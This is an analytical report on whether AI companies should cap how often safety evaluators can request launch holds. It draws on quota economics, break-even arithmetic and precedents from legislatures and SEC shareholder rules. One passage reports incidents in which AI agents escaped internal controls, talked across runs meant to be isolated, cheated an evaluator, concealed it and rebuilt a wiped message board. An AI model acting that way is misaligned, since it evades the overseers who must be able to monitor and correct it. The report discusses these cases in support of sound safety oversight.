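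The proof assumes that the decisions are numerous, similar and independent of each other, and that whoever sets the budget knows how often each kind of case occurs. It also assumes that each person's total benefit is the sum of her benefits from the separate decisions, and that nothing the others know would change her preferences. That last assumption is reasonable for people choosing an office carpet, but much less so for people judging whether a model is dangerous, because each of them would want to see what the others had found. Jackson and Sonnenschein say that a roughly honest outcome is still possible without that assumption, but that in some settings people could also settle into very dishonest ones.

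The share of decisions on which a budget might force someone to make a false claim shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of decisions. With only twenty decisions a year, that share is about 22%, compared with 1% for ten thousand. In the original scheme, people must use their whole budget, so a researcher with two claims would have to declare two dangers even in a safe year. A cap would not require this, because she could leave requests unused.

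Ball and Kattwinkel (2023), in *Quota Mechanisms*, calculated the errors a quota causes when there are few cases or when it doesn't match the actual need. In their example, a teacher must follow a grading curve in a class where every student deserves an A. One mismatch can cause what they call a "cascade of lies", in which a student who deserves an A gets a B, which pushes someone else down to a C. The errors can be modest. A doctor with 100 patients and a suitable prescription quota would give the wrong medication to at most five of them on average. With many patients, a quota that understates the need by one percentage point leads to errors for less than 2% of them.

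These results are reassuring if somebody has a good estimate of how often a stop is needed. Ball and Kattwinkel also prove that no scheme of this type can get the decisions right across a range of possible frequencies, however many decisions it links. An AI company doesn't know whether 2% or 20% of its decisions are dangerous, and last year's figure may not apply to next year's models.

In *Storable votes*, Casella (2005) studied a more flexible budget, in which committee members get one vote at each meeting and can save it for a later one. In her simplest example, two members meet twice, and how much each cares about a decision is equally likely to be anything from zero to some maximum. Each should vote at the first meeting only if she cares at least half the maximum amount. The members' expected gain over deciding by coin toss is then one eighth larger than under ordinary voting.

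Casella proves that saving votes helps two members on average, however many times they meet. But in the same example with three or five members, ordinary voting does better. Saving votes helps more reliably when the committee is larger, the series of meetings is longer or fewer members have extreme preferences. She assumes that each member's feelings are independent of other members' feelings and of their own at earlier meetings, which she admits is not ideal for her own example, the European Central Bank. Warnings also differ from votes because they concern facts rather than preferences, so a company can be wrong about them, for example about whether its model will disable its monitoring.

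*Managing Persuasion Robustly* (Bergemann, Gan and Li, 2023) makes the best formal argument for a quota when a company suspects that an evaluator likes delay for its own sake but doesn't know how much. The paper assumes that an adviser (here, the evaluator) wants what the decision-maker (the company) wants, plus something extra that depends only on which action the decision-maker takes. The decision-maker doesn't know this bias or what evidence the adviser could produce. If the company promises in advance to hold exactly two launches in twenty, the evaluator can't get more delay by exaggerating, so she may as well design the tests that best identify the two most dangerous launches. The paper proves that a quota protects the decision-maker best in the worst case, under several definitions of "worst".

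The difficulty is that the company must promise to keep to the quota, so if tests showed that a third launch was dangerous, it would have to go ahead anyway. A chief executive might stick to such a rule when cutting 10% of the staff in every division, an example from the paper, but no sensible board would do so with a model it believed could cause a catastrophe. The size of the quota also matters. With two possible actions, the best quota balances the worst result of holding too rarely against the worst result of holding too often. If a missed danger does far more harm than a delay, that balance should favour a generous quota of holds.

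### When a hold is worth the delay

To say that people ask too often, a company needs some idea of how often they should ask. A hold is worthwhile if

p × L > D,

where p is the probability of danger, L is the loss that the hold would avoid and D is the cost of the delay. Dividing by L gives the break-even probability, D / L. A three-day hold at $5 million a day costs $15 million. If the danger would cost $1 billion, the hold pays for itself whenever the probability of danger is above 15 / 1,000, or 1.5%.

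This assumes that three days are enough to find the danger and prevent the loss. If the hold works only half the time, the break-even probability doubles to 3%.

Most justified requests near the line will therefore be false alarms, 49 in 50 if the probability of a real problem is 2%. A company that granted all 50 would spend $750 million on delay and avoid, on average, one loss of $1 billion. Its managers would remember 49 wasted holds and might well conclude that the safety team was raising alarms without good reason. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that a high number of stops is ambiguous, since it can come from vigilant supervision or poor controls earlier in the process.

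The managers could be right if the stakes were lower. If the danger would cost $20 million, a $15 million hold would be worthwhile only when the danger was more than 75% likely, so someone whose alarms were usually false would be wasting the company's money.

By the same formula, a second request about the same model can be reasonable even after a justified refusal. Suppose the evaluator first puts the probability of danger at 1%. The expected loss is $10 million, so the company is right to refuse a hold that costs $15 million. Then she runs another test and gets a result that is four times as likely if the danger is real. By Bayes' rule, the probability rises to 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.99), or 3.9%, and the expected loss rises to $39 million. A rule that allowed only one request per model would prevent her from asking again, even though the hold would now be worth its cost.

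### What a cap of two would miss

Suppose a company makes 20 major decisions a year, such as starting a large training run or releasing a model. Each has an independent 10% chance of being dangerous, so on average two a year are. An evaluator recognises every dangerous decision and never raises a false alarm. Each of her requests leads to a hold that prevents the loss, but she may make only two requests a year.

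The number of dangers follows the binomial distribution. The probability of exactly k dangers is

P(k) = C(20, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(20 − k),

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k decisions out of 20. This gives

- P(0) = 0.9^20 = 0.122
- P(1) = 20 × 0.1 × 0.9^19 = 0.270
- P(2) = 190 × 0.1^2 × 0.9^18 = 0.285

These probabilities add up to 0.677, so the chance of more than two dangers is about 32%. In roughly one year in three, the evaluator will run out of requests before the last danger appears.

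She makes one request in a year with one danger and two in a year with two or more. The probability of two or more is 1 − 0.122 − 0.270 = 0.608, so she challenges an average of 0.270 × 1 + 0.608 × 2 = 1.49 dangers a year. The other 0.51 go ahead unchallenged and, at $1 billion each, cost the company an expected $513 million a year. Refusing to hear about them saves the company less than $8 million in delays.

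A higher cap quickly does less damage:

| Requests allowed per year | Chance of more dangers than requests | Dangers left unchallenged in an average year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 1.12 |
| 2 | 32% | 0.51 |
| 3 | 13% | 0.19 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.06 |
| 5 | 1% | 0.01 |

A cap equal to the average number of dangers is too tight, even though it looks fair, because requests are partly meant for unusually bad years. A cap of five would almost never silence this evaluator, but it would still restrain someone who wanted to hold up all 20 decisions. The most she could cost the company in delay would fall from $300 million to $75 million.

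Letting unused requests carry over, as Casella's votes do, also helps. With four requests over two years, the evaluator would leave 0.37 dangers a year unchallenged instead of 0.51.

### Weak evidence and saved requests

No real evaluator recognises every danger. Suppose instead that one decision in ten sets off a strong alarm, and 60% of those decisions are dangerous. Another two in ten set off a weak alarm, and 15% of those are dangerous. The remaining seven in ten look fine, and only 1.4% of those are dangerous, just below the break-even probability of 1.5%. About one decision in ten is still dangerous.

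In an average year this evaluator sees two strong alarms and four weak ones. All six justify a hold, although 70% of them are false. With no cap, she requests six holds, which cost $90 million and catch 1.8 of the two expected dangers.

With a cap of two requests, the number of dangers she catches depends on when she asks. If she uses both requests on the first two alarms of the year, she catches only 0.60 dangers on average. If she saves them for strong alarms, she catches 0.89. The best plan, which catches 0.92, is to ignore weak alarms for most of the year and then start acting on weak ones too as the remaining decisions run out, because a request left unused at the end of the year does no good.

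Saving her requests is therefore sensible, but she still catches only about half as many dangers as she would without the cap. The company saves between $60 million and $70 million in delays but loses an extra $880 million or so to dangers that she might have stopped. When she lets a launch pass in March, her managers also can't tell whether she thinks it is safe or is saving a request for something worse.

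A cap does better when the dangers are less serious. If each danger would cost only $50 million, the break-even probability is 30%, and the weak alarms no longer justify a hold. A researcher who still requests a hold for all six alarms costs the company $90 million in delays and saves it $90 million in losses, so it only breaks even. If a cap of two makes her reserve her requests for strong alarms, the company comes out about $22 million ahead. It would come out $30 million ahead if she had no cap and requested holds only for strong alarms.

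The cap helps here only if it changes which alarms she chooses. If she is indifferent between stopping a dangerous launch and stopping a harmless one, she will use her requests on the first two alarms, and the company will again gain nothing except lower delay costs. Jackson and Sonnenschein's result has the same limitation, because a budget can make people reveal what they care about most without making them care about danger.

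### Why AI safety work doesn't fit the assumptions well

The calculation for the cap treats dangers as independent, but at an AI company one flaw can make many decisions dangerous at once. For example, the company's internal agents may share the same monitoring and permissions. Charnock and colleagues attribute recent escapes at OpenAI and Anthropic to weaknesses in such internal controls.

The Hugging Face break-in was one of several incidents. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that between May and July 2026 OpenAI's agents also communicated between runs that were supposed to be separate, and cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. OpenAI wiped the message board the agents had been using, but the agents built another within days of evaluations restarting. An employee limited to two stop requests a year could easily have used both before the worst incidents happened.

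A cap blocks more real warnings if the dangers are concentrated in certain years. Suppose that in one year out of five a shared flaw raises the probability of danger to 30% for every decision, while in the other four years it is 5%. The long-run average is still 10%, and the chance of more than two dangers in a year falls from 32% to 25%. But the bad years have six dangers on average, and the evaluator can challenge only two of them, so the average number left unchallenged across all years rises from 0.51 to 0.88 a year. A cap based on several quiet years would be too low in a bad year, when the company most needs warnings.

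Clustering would matter less if one request could deal with the common cause. An evaluator who found that a monitor had stopped working could use a single request to ask the company to hold every run that depended on it. But she would first have to realise that the problems were connected, and early signs like the odd traffic at OpenAI can be hard to interpret.

Losses are also unequal. If one danger in ten would cost $9.1 billion and the rest $100 million each, the average is still $1 billion. A cap of two then does less harm if the evaluator can tell the two kinds apart, because she can save her requests for the biggest dangers, and more than two of those would turn up in only about one year in a thousand. If she can't tell them apart, and with only early evidence she probably can't, she will use her requests on whichever dangers come first, and one in ten of the dangers she has to let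 through will be a $9.1 billion one.

Finally, safety staff share information. Five researchers with two requests each have ten in total, but if they all read the same logs, all five may file about the same danger, or each may wait for someone else to use up a request. They could agree on who should file, but people who wanted to obstruct a launch could coordinate in the same way. Jackson and Sonnenschein avoid much of this problem by assuming that each person's private information is independent of everyone else's. Overlapping information can also be useful to a company, because managers can compare what two people say about the same logs, with or without a cap.

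If the whole staff shared a single yearly cap, anyone who wanted a risky launch in June to go ahead could use up the requests in January on things that didn't matter.

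## What happened when legislatures limited repeated objections?

For centuries, legislatures have dealt with repeated objections mostly by requiring many people to object together, allowing one objection per bill, or letting a presiding officer refuse motions that only waste time. They have rarely given each member a limited number of objections to use, as the economists' models propose. Requiring more people to object did make objections rarer, but determined groups often collected the extra signatures or found another procedure, and promises of restraint mostly failed.

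| Procedure | Who may object | What an objection does | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberum veto, Poland-Lithuania | Any one deputy | Ends the session and cancels its laws | None |
| Alarm bell, Belgium | Three quarters of a language group in one chamber | Suspends a bill for up to 30 days while the cabinet gives an opinion | Once per group for each bill |
| Petition of concern, Northern Ireland | 30 members, since 2022 from more than one party | The measure then needs support from both unionists and nationalists | No cap on number; some subjects excluded since 2022 |
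| Yellow card, European Union | National parliaments holding a third of the votes, or a quarter on some justice matters | The European Commission must reconsider its proposal | Eight weeks from receiving the proposal |
| Dilatory motions, US House | Any member may make a motion | Takes up the House's time | The Speaker refuses motions that are only meant to delay |

### Poland: one objector and no limit

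In the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth, a single deputy could end a session of the Sejm, its parliament, by objecting. Deputies treated the laws of a session as one package, so an objection on the last day cancelled everything they had already agreed.

The Sejm had long worked by unanimity, but dissenters usually gave way under pressure from their colleagues. In 1652 a deputy named Władysław Siciński refused to let a session run past its normal end, and the others accepted that they could not continue. In 1669 a deputy broke up a session before its time ran out, and in 1688 the Sejm collapsed before electing a presiding officer. Historians usually count about 150 sessions between 1573 and 1763, and roughly a third of them passed no laws. Under Augustus III, who reigned for thirty years until 1763, only one session passed any.

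Limiting each deputy to one veto would have made little difference, because one veto was enough to block a measure and there were well over a hundred deputies. A foreign ambassador who wanted to keep the Commonwealth from raising an army needed to bribe only one of them.

Historians disagree about how much the veto contributed to the country's decline. Władysław Konopczyński, who published the classic history of the veto in 1918, thought it did enormous damage. Others treat it more as a symptom. The deputies who broke up sessions were often working for a great noble family or a foreign court, and those patrons could also waste a session with speeches and procedural quarrels. The economist Dalibor Roháč argued in 2008 that unanimity had made sense in a country divided by religion and region, since no group had to fear a hostile majority. Both views have some merit. Unanimity was tolerable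 for generations while dissenters felt obliged to yield, but it became ruinous once powerful people were willing to pay them to hold out.

The nobles could get around the veto by forming a confederation, a temporary league whose Sejm decided by majority. Reformers used one in 1764. Russia, Prussia and Austria used the same device in 1773 so that a single deputy couldn't stop the Sejm from approving their seizure of Polish territory. The veto was therefore unavailable when there was perhaps the strongest reason to use it. A new constitution abolished it in 1791, but the neighbouring powers had divided up the rest of the country by 1795, which left little time to see whether the Sejm worked better without it.

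Jean-Jacques Rousseau proposed a different solution in his *Considerations on the Government of Poland*, written in the early 1770s. He would have kept the veto for fundamental laws and put anyone who used it on trial some months later. The court would have had to either sentence the objector to death or honour him for life. This would certainly have discouraged bribed deputies, but it would also have silenced honest ones who were not certain they were right.

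### Belgium: one suspension per bill

Belgium's alarm bell is the closest parallel to a hold with a repeat limit. Dutch-speakers outnumber French-speakers in the federal parliament. Since 1970, the constitution has let either group interrupt a bill that it thinks would gravely damage relations between the two communities. To do so under what is now Article 54, three quarters of the group's members in either chamber must sign a motion giving their reasons, after the committee reports and before the final vote. Budgets and laws that already need a special majority are exempt.

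The motion suspends the bill and sends it to the cabinet, which has 30 days to give a reasoned opinion. Apart from the prime minister, the cabinet must have equal numbers of Dutch- and French-speaking ministers, so the objectors are not outnumbered there. The chamber then votes on the opinion or on the bill, with any amendments. The same group can't file another such motion against that bill.

Language groups have used the procedure against a bill only twice:

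- In 1985, French-speakers objected to a bill on university education in the province of Limburg. An election followed that October, and within four years a constitutional reform had given control of most education to the language communities, so similar federal bills were much less likely to arise.
- On 29 April 2010, French-speakers objected to a bill to split the electoral district of Brussels-Halle-Vilvoorde. According to *Belgium Alarm bell sounded* (2010), the government had already fallen over the same dispute. Parliament dissolved within days without passing the bill, and a later parliament split the district in 2012, after the parties had negotiated a wider settlement.

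The procedure has been used only twice in more than half a century, which could mean that it silenced minorities. Cornet (2008) instead attributes the rarity to the procedure's purpose, which is mainly to deter. If the ministers cannot agree on an opinion, the government may resign and early elections may follow. That risk gives a Dutch-speaking majority good reason to avoid provoking the procedure's use, and French-speakers equally good reason not to use it. Rarity alone does not show which group's reason mattered more, though the risk clearly influenced French-speakers in the Brussels dispute.

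In November 2007, Dutch-speaking members of a committee voted to split the district without any support from French-speakers. The French-speaking parties responded with a milder procedure for conflicts of interest, though they could have waited and relied only on the alarm bell in the full chamber. The milder procedure lets one of Belgium's parliaments suspend a bill in another by a three-quarters vote. The two parliaments then negotiate for 60 days. If they fail, the Senate has 30 days to give an opinion, and a committee of federal and regional ministers has another 30 to seek a consensus. After that, the bill can proceed even without an agreement.

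Each Belgian parliament can suspend a given bill only once, but several parliaments can do so in turn. Cornet recounts that the French Community's parliament was the first to suspend the bill. Its suspension ended on 8 May 2008, and the assembly for French-speakers in Brussels began another on 9 May. He predicted that the Walloon and German-speaking parliaments might follow, and both did. Each suspension was meant to last 120 days, but holidays didn't count, so the four together delayed the bill for more than two years.

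A limit of one request per person at an AI company would leave the same gap, because colleagues who shared a worry could take turns filing. In Belgium, French-speakers had real interests at stake and eventually won concessions for some voters in the suburbs, so the delay was not necessarily obstruction. But their view of the bill would have been clear with fewer than four suspensions.

The limit on Belgium's language alarm bell has stayed the same since 1970, so no before-and-after comparison of its use is possible. A separate alarm bell, used in the parliaments of the language communities, protects people from ideological discrimination. In December 2025 the Belgian Council of Ministers approved draft laws to abolish this second alarm bell.

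### Northern Ireland: 115 petitions and a reform

Northern Ireland is a better test because its rules changed. Under the 1998 Good Friday Agreement, 30 members of its Assembly could sign a petition of concern against almost any bill, amendment or motion, which then needed cross-community support. agendaNi's *Unionists veto EU observer status motion* explains that this means either a majority of the unionists voting and a majority of the nationalists voting, or 60% of all votes, including at least 40% in each group. A petition therefore gives any 30 members close to a veto if they can count on the rest of their own community.

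Members of the Northern Ireland Assembly at first used the petition of concern sparingly. Assembly researchers counted 33 petitions in the four-year term that ended in 2011, 20 of them in its last year, and 16 in the first two years of the next term. That next term had 115 petitions in all by its end in 2016, according to The Detail's *Stormont's petition of concern used 115 times in five years*, so about 99 came in its last three years.

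The 115 petitions concerned only 31 bills and motions, and 84% of the petitions concerned 14 pieces of legislation, because members filed a separate petition against each amendment they disliked. The Democratic Unionist Party (DUP) opposed 47 changes to a single welfare bill. A company that capped stop requests would likewise have to decide whether a request covering forty training runs counted as one request or forty.

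The threshold restrained every party except the largest. The DUP had 38 seats and signed 86 petitions, 82 of them without any other party. Professor Tonge described this to MPs as "a solo run" (Hansard, *Northern Ireland (Ministers, Elections and Petitions of Concern) Bill (First sitting) Debate*, 2021). Sinn Féin, the largest nationalist party, had won 29 seats in 2011, one too few to petition alone. It signed 29 successful petitions, and three others failed for lack of signatures. A fixed signature requirement is easier for a large, disciplined group to meet than for a small one, whichever has the better case.

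Some of the petitions had little to do with protecting either community. In less than four years, the official who investigates complaints against Assembly members found five guilty of misconduct, and petitions blocked any penalty for three of them. In November 2015 the Assembly voted for same-sex marriage by a majority of one, and the DUP used a petition to block it. Alex Schwartz, a legal scholar who has long studied the procedure, told The Detail, "It's not so much the frequency of use but the kind of use". That seems right, because a cap of ten petitions a term would have avoided many votes on welfare amendments, but a party could still have kept enough petitions to block same-sex marriage and protect its own members from discipline.

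The Assembly kept working and did not collapse as the Polish Sejm had. Schwartz found in 2014 that the Assembly had passed 86 laws since 2007, only 15 fewer than the Scottish Parliament, where members have no such veto. This count doesn't show what the Assembly dropped or weakened to avoid a petition.

The parties first tried voluntary restraint. In a 2015 agreement, the DUP and Sinn Féin promised to use petitions only in exceptional circumstances and to explain the harm they feared. They were supposed to send the new guidance to the Speaker within a month but had not done so ten months later. The UK government's *First Report on the Use of the Petition of Concern Mechanism* records that the parties promised again in 2020 to petition only "as a last resort".

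Parliament in London changed the law in 2022. According to Slugger O'Toole's *Has Northern Ireland's community veto problem been solved?* (2026), the 30 signatures must now come from more than one party, and the Speaker and deputy speakers may not sign. The Assembly waits 14 days after a petition, and at least 30 members must then confirm it. Petitions may no longer block the discipline of members or motions without legal or procedural effect.

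Petitions had become rare well before the 2022 law. agendaNi reports that no petition succeeded between November 2015 and January 2026. The Assembly was not functioning for about five of those years, and the DUP won 28 seats in the March 2017 election, so it could no longer petition alone. These two facts probably explain more of the decline than the law does.

Petitions have since blocked at least three measures, all in 2026:

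| Vote | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 12 January | A non-binding motion supporting observer status for Northern Ireland in the European Parliament | Defeated |
| 30 June | An amendment raising the age of criminal responsibility from 10 to 14, with exceptions | Failed |
| 24 November | A bill requiring a workforce plan for Irish-language schools | Fell |

The first of these should have been impossible under the reform, because the motion had no legal effect. But the Assembly had not yet written the new exclusions into its standing orders, which are its rules of procedure. A committee was still considering drafts more than two weeks later, according to the Northern Ireland Assembly's *Committee on Procedures Minutes of Proceedings 28 January 2026* (2026). An employee with a new right to be heard could face the same problem if the company announced the right but never told its compliance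 staff how to apply it.

The rule about parties nearly stopped the June petition. Slugger O'Toole's *One Bill, Three Stories, Zero Changes* (2026) reports that the DUP needed help from the smaller Ulster Unionist Party, and only four of that party's eight members signed. Ulster Unionist leader Jon Burrows called these "the four signatures we needed", so a single refusal would have stopped the petition. Schwartz expects the rule to let more legislation through over time, since a veto that needs two parties is harder to trigger.

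The wait seems to have achieved less. The Irish Examiner's *Delay to vote on age of criminal responsibility after Northern Ireland incidents* reported that members would not vote until after 29 June, and the amendment formally failed the next day. In November, members debated the Irish-language bill for nearly three hours, waited two weeks, and voted much as expected. Tuairisc.ie's *Bille Gaelscolaíochta Shinn Féin caite i dtraipisí i ndiaidh vóta i Stormont* reports that 43 of the 73 members present supported the bill, but it lacked the necessary unionist votes.

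Some of the reasons for that last petition look weak. Slugger O'Toole's *Weekly Bulletin 14/11/26* (2026) reports that the DUP's leader linked it to Sinn Féin's "arrogance" in an unrelated dispute over a parade. Burrows, who also opposed the bill, said it would cost money and duplicate existing work. Neither reason describes an obvious threat to unionists as a community, and Schwartz called the supposed harm to them "strained". Yet the Assembly has no working way to reject a petition for having bad reasons. The Good Friday Agreement provides for a special committee to check whether a measure meets equality requirements, but the Assembly doesn't use it.

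Schwartz's latest calculations suggest that the system has become less fair in one respect. He estimates each party's chance of casting a decisive vote if all coalitions are equally likely. By that measure, the Alliance Party, whose members identify as neither unionist nor nationalist, has about 41 percentage points less voting power in a cross-community vote than in a simple majority vote. Only the DUP has more. Real coalitions are not equally likely, so the exact figures warrant some caution, but the votes of members outside the two main groups do count for less.

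### The European Union: objections that halt nothing

The EU's yellow card is much weaker than either of these. It lets national parliaments object that a proposed EU law breaches subsidiarity, the principle that the EU should act only when its member states cannot achieve the aim well enough on their own. Each country's parliament has two votes, split between the chambers if it has two. A chamber has eight weeks after receiving a proposal to send its objection, called a reasoned opinion. If objections represent at least a third of all votes, or a quarter for proposals on police and criminal justice cooperation, the European Commission must review the proposal. The Commission can then keep, change or withdraw the proposal, but must give reasons.

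Parliaments have reached the threshold three times since the procedure began in December 2009:

| Proposal | Votes against | Votes needed | The Commission's answer | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on the right to strike, 2012 | 19 of 54 | 18 | Withdrew the proposal but denied any breach | The rules never became law |
| A European public prosecutor, 2013 | 18 of 56 | 14 | Kept the proposal | Twenty countries agreed in 2017 to create the office without the others |
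| Pay for workers posted abroad, 2016 | 22 of 56 | 19 | Kept the proposal | An amended version became law in 2018 |

The Commission has never accepted that any of the three proposals breached subsidiarity. It withdrew the first because it doubted that governments and the European Parliament would pass it. The yellow card therefore looks more like a measure of political opposition than a finding of error, and some scholars think the parliaments used it that way. In "Yellow card, but no foul", their 2013 article on the strike proposal, Federico Fabbrini and Katarzyna Granat argued that most of the parliaments' objections were not about subsidiarity.

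It is harder to say whether the threshold suppressed objections. In its annual reports, the Commission counted 88 reasoned opinions in 2013, 8 in 2015, 65 in 2016 and none in 2019. The threshold was the same throughout, so something else must explain the swings. One likely cause is the number of new proposals, which fell in 2015 and again in 2019, when a new Commission was taking office. A chamber can also send an opinion even if it does not expect the objections to reach a third of the votes, and the Commission will still reply. Objectors who fall short therefore lose less under this system than in Belgium, where a motion signed by only 70% of a language group does not suspend anything.

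The deadline may be the tighter constraint. Within eight weeks, a parliament has to notice the proposal, study it, agree on an opinion and persuade parliaments in other countries to do the same. Ian Cooper's 2015 study of the strike proposal found that this took deliberate coordination, and that the Danish parliament was prominent in organising it. A task force recommended twelve weeks in 2018, but that would have required a change to the EU treaties. The Commission instead agreed to leave the days around Christmas out of the eight weeks. Parliaments have issued three cards in well over a decade, but we can't tell from that how many more they would have issued with an extra month.

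Under the yellow card procedure, enough objections oblige the decision-maker to publish its reasons, which OpenAI's safety concerns policy does not require. The Commission answered the 2013 and 2016 cards in detailed public documents. But it was judging objections to its own work, and it rejected them both times.

### The US House: judging the motive

The US House of Representatives limits obstruction more directly, by forbidding the Speaker to entertain a "dilatory motion", meaning one that a member makes only to use up time.

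For years before 1890, the minority party could stall the House by demanding one roll call after another on motions to adjourn. Its members would also sit silently while the clerk called their names, so the record showed too few members present to do business. In 1890 the Republican Speaker, Thomas Reed, began counting the silent Democrats as present, and some of them shouted in protest as he read out their names. Two weeks later, the House adopted rules that supported him and banned dilatory motions.

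The Speaker decides which motions are dilatory, usually after another member complains. The weakness of this rule is that the Speaker leads the majority party and wants its bills to pass, so the minority's motives are judged by the person it is trying to delay. Reed sometimes refused to hear appeals against his rulings, saying the appeals were dilatory too. His opponents called him a czar and pointed out that in 1880, when his own party was in the minority, he had defended sitting silent as a way to alert the country to a bad bill.

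When the Democrats took over the House in 1891, they abandoned much of Reed's system. Reed then used the old tactics against them so effectively that in 1894 the Democrats also began counting silent members toward a quorum. The party that had suffered most from Reed's rules chose to bring part of them back, which is some evidence that the rules served a real need.

The House also limits some motions by number. While it is considering a motion to suspend the rules and pass a bill quickly, the Speaker may allow one motion to adjourn and then no other motion until the vote. A similar limit applies while members consider the terms for debating a bill. Applying these limits doesn't require anyone to judge a member's motives. The Speaker may not refuse some demands at all. For example, the US Constitution entitles one fifth of the members present to demand a recorded vote, and the Speaker cannot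 reject that demand as dilatory.

A limit of one works well for motions to adjourn because a second motion adds no new information. In early 2021 Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican whom the House had removed from her committees, moved to adjourn several times, and each time the members had to stop what they were doing and vote. The result was predictable because nothing had happened to make them want to adjourn. An evaluator's second stop request can add information if she has run another test since the first. But the person ruling on it might still have a conflict of interest, as the Speaker does. If the head of the release can reject requests as obstruction, he will be judging the motives of someone who wants to delay his own product.

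### How far the comparison goes

Legislators often object because a law would hurt the people they represent. Parliaments in eleven countries opposed the 2016 proposal on posted workers. Ten of those countries were in central and eastern Europe, whose workers gained from being cheaper to hire abroad. Their objection was proper, and no test could have shown it to be true or false. A threshold makes some sense for a dispute like that because the number of signatures shows how many people care.

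The evaluator's warning is a factual claim, so she may be right even if nobody agrees with her, and thirty signatures from colleagues who haven't read the logs would add little. A 14-day waiting period could be more useful to her than it was in Northern Ireland, where the members had made up their minds before it began. She could use the time to repeat the test hundreds of times and perhaps find out whether the fault was in the model or the test.

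Legislators also risk less by objecting than safety staff do. The DUP's opponents could not dismiss its members for their petitions, and a French-speaking deputy who signed the alarm bell motion would probably have pleased his voters. Safety staff work for the company they are asking to stop, and it can dismiss them. A limit that would only annoy a politician might deter a nervous researcher from asking at all, particularly if using up her one request would mark her as difficult.

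Finally, a legislature can usually pass a delayed bill later. Belgium split its electoral district in 2012, and same-sex couples in Northern Ireland could marry from 2020, after Parliament in London had acted. People lost important years waiting, but the delays did not prevent the changes. An AI company can also launch a model a week late. If it launches on time despite an evaluator's correct warning, it can withdraw the model the next day, but it cannot retrieve a copy of the weights that someone stole overnight.

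## What happened when companies and regulators limited repeat proposals and tips?

In the United States, the two best-documented limits come from the SEC, the federal securities regulator. One lets companies keep a shareholder's proposal off the ballot for a few years if it did badly in earlier votes. The other lets the SEC bar people from its whistleblower award programme after three frivolous claims for money. Neither rule stops anyone from sending a warning. A limit on reports to a company's own hotline could, but nobody appears to have published a test of one.

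### Shareholder proposals that lose a vote

Before its annual meeting, an American public company sends shareholders a proxy statement listing what they will vote on. SEC Rule 14a-8 requires the company to include proposals from shareholders who have met a minimum holding, such as $2,000 of stock for three years. The proposals cover subjects such as climate policy and executive pay. Most are advisory, so the board can ignore them even if they pass. Submitting a proposal costs the shareholder almost nothing, while the company and its other shareholders pay for it to be printed, read and answered.

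SEC Rule 14a-8 lets a company leave a shareholder proposal out of its proxy materials if shareholders voted on substantially the same subject in the past five calendar years, the latest vote was in the past three, and support was too low. The SEC's *Procedural Requirements and Resubmission Thresholds Under Exchange Act Rule 14a-8* (2020) raised the required levels of support for the first time since 1954.

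| Earlier votes in the past five years | Support needed before the change | Support needed now |
|---|---|---|
| One | 3% | 5% |
| Two | 6% | 15% |
| Three or more | 10% | 25% |

Suppose a first proposal wins 4% of the vote in 2026. The company can refuse anything on that subject at its 2027, 2028 and 2029 meetings. In 2030 it can no longer refuse on this ground. Rewording the proposal doesn't help, because the test concerns its substance. When the SEC revised the rule in 1983, it noted complaints about people who changed a few words each year to keep raising the same issue.

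This limit is gentler than the yearly caps that economists' models suggest. Everyone gets a first vote, and a proposal with steady support of 30% can come back every year. Whether a proposal can return depends on how much support it received, and the number of past attempts only determines how much it needs.

### The SEC's case for raising the thresholds

Under the SEC's old thresholds, shareholders could resubmit at least 90% of proposals, but only about 6.5% of those that failed the first time later won a majority. The SEC concluded that shareholders were repeatedly paying to consider ideas that most of them had firmly rejected.

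It then checked how many eventual winners the new thresholds would have stopped. Of the proposals that won a majority between 2011 and 2018, about 90% did so on their first attempt. Of the rest, 60% had received at least 40% of the vote on their first attempt. In a summary published with the new rule, the SEC (2020) added that 98% of these later winners had received more than 5% on their first attempt. Twenty-two of them needed three or more attempts, and about 95% of those had received more than 15% on their second, so the second threshold would probably have delayed one proposal.

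This is fairly good evidence that the thresholds block few proposals that go on to win soon afterwards. However, one of the SEC's figures is informative only about proposals that needed a fourth attempt. The SEC found that all the late winners it studied got more than 25% on their third or later attempt, but any proposal that wins on its third attempt must get more than half the vote anyway.

The SEC also worded its 98% figure in two ways. In the summary, the figure means that 2% of winning proposals had started below 5%, but in a footnote to the final rule, the SEC wrote that only 2% of proposals that started below 5% had gone on to win. If 50 proposals won late and one of them had started below 5%, the first claim would be true whether 40 or 400 proposals had started that low, but the second would not. The summary is probably right, because the SEC described its sample as winners, and a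 sample of winners can't show how often proposals that start below 5% go on to win. A company that counted its past false alarms could easily make the same mistake.

The savings to companies were small. The SEC put the cost of handling a proposal between $20,000, roughly the price of printing and posting it, and $150,000, which includes lawyers and managers' time. Shareholders had submitted 831 proposals for meetings in 2018, and the new thresholds would have let companies exclude about 5% of them. That would save $831,000 a year at the lower cost and $6.23 million at the higher, or at most about $2,100 for each company in the Russell 3000 index. The SEC called these estimates upper bounds. It also expected other shareholders to save a significant amount of reading time, which it could not quantify.

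The regulator did not estimate what companies might lose when a useful proposal had to wait. It argued that judging the merits of proposals was not its job, and that the loss might be low because a proposal could return later. That is a defensible position for a regulator, but it leaves the comparison of costs and savings incomplete. If one blocked proposal in fifty would have been worth more than $7.5 million to its company, the limit would cost more than it saved, even if blocking each proposal saved $150,000.

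### Arguments about slow ideas and new facts

Opponents of the change pointed to reforms that took decades to catch on. In the 1980s, many companies elected only some of their directors each year, which made it hard to replace a whole board. Proposals to end this practice got less than 10% of the vote in 1987 and 81% in 2012. Proposals on climate change got less than 5% in 1998 and later won some majorities. A review of eight years of winning proposals could easily miss how such ideas started. The SEC replied that a few years off the ballot would not end an idea's chances, since its supporters could keep talking to the company and other shareholders.

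The AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation, objected that boards often adopt a reform once they see that it will win, so nobody can count the proposals that would have won if the vote had gone ahead. The SEC answered that counting those as winners would be speculative. It had to work with votes it could observe, but its figure for the success rate, 6.5%, probably understates how often persistence succeeds. Other investors said a proposal could also succeed by prompting a settlement or making managers aware of a problem.

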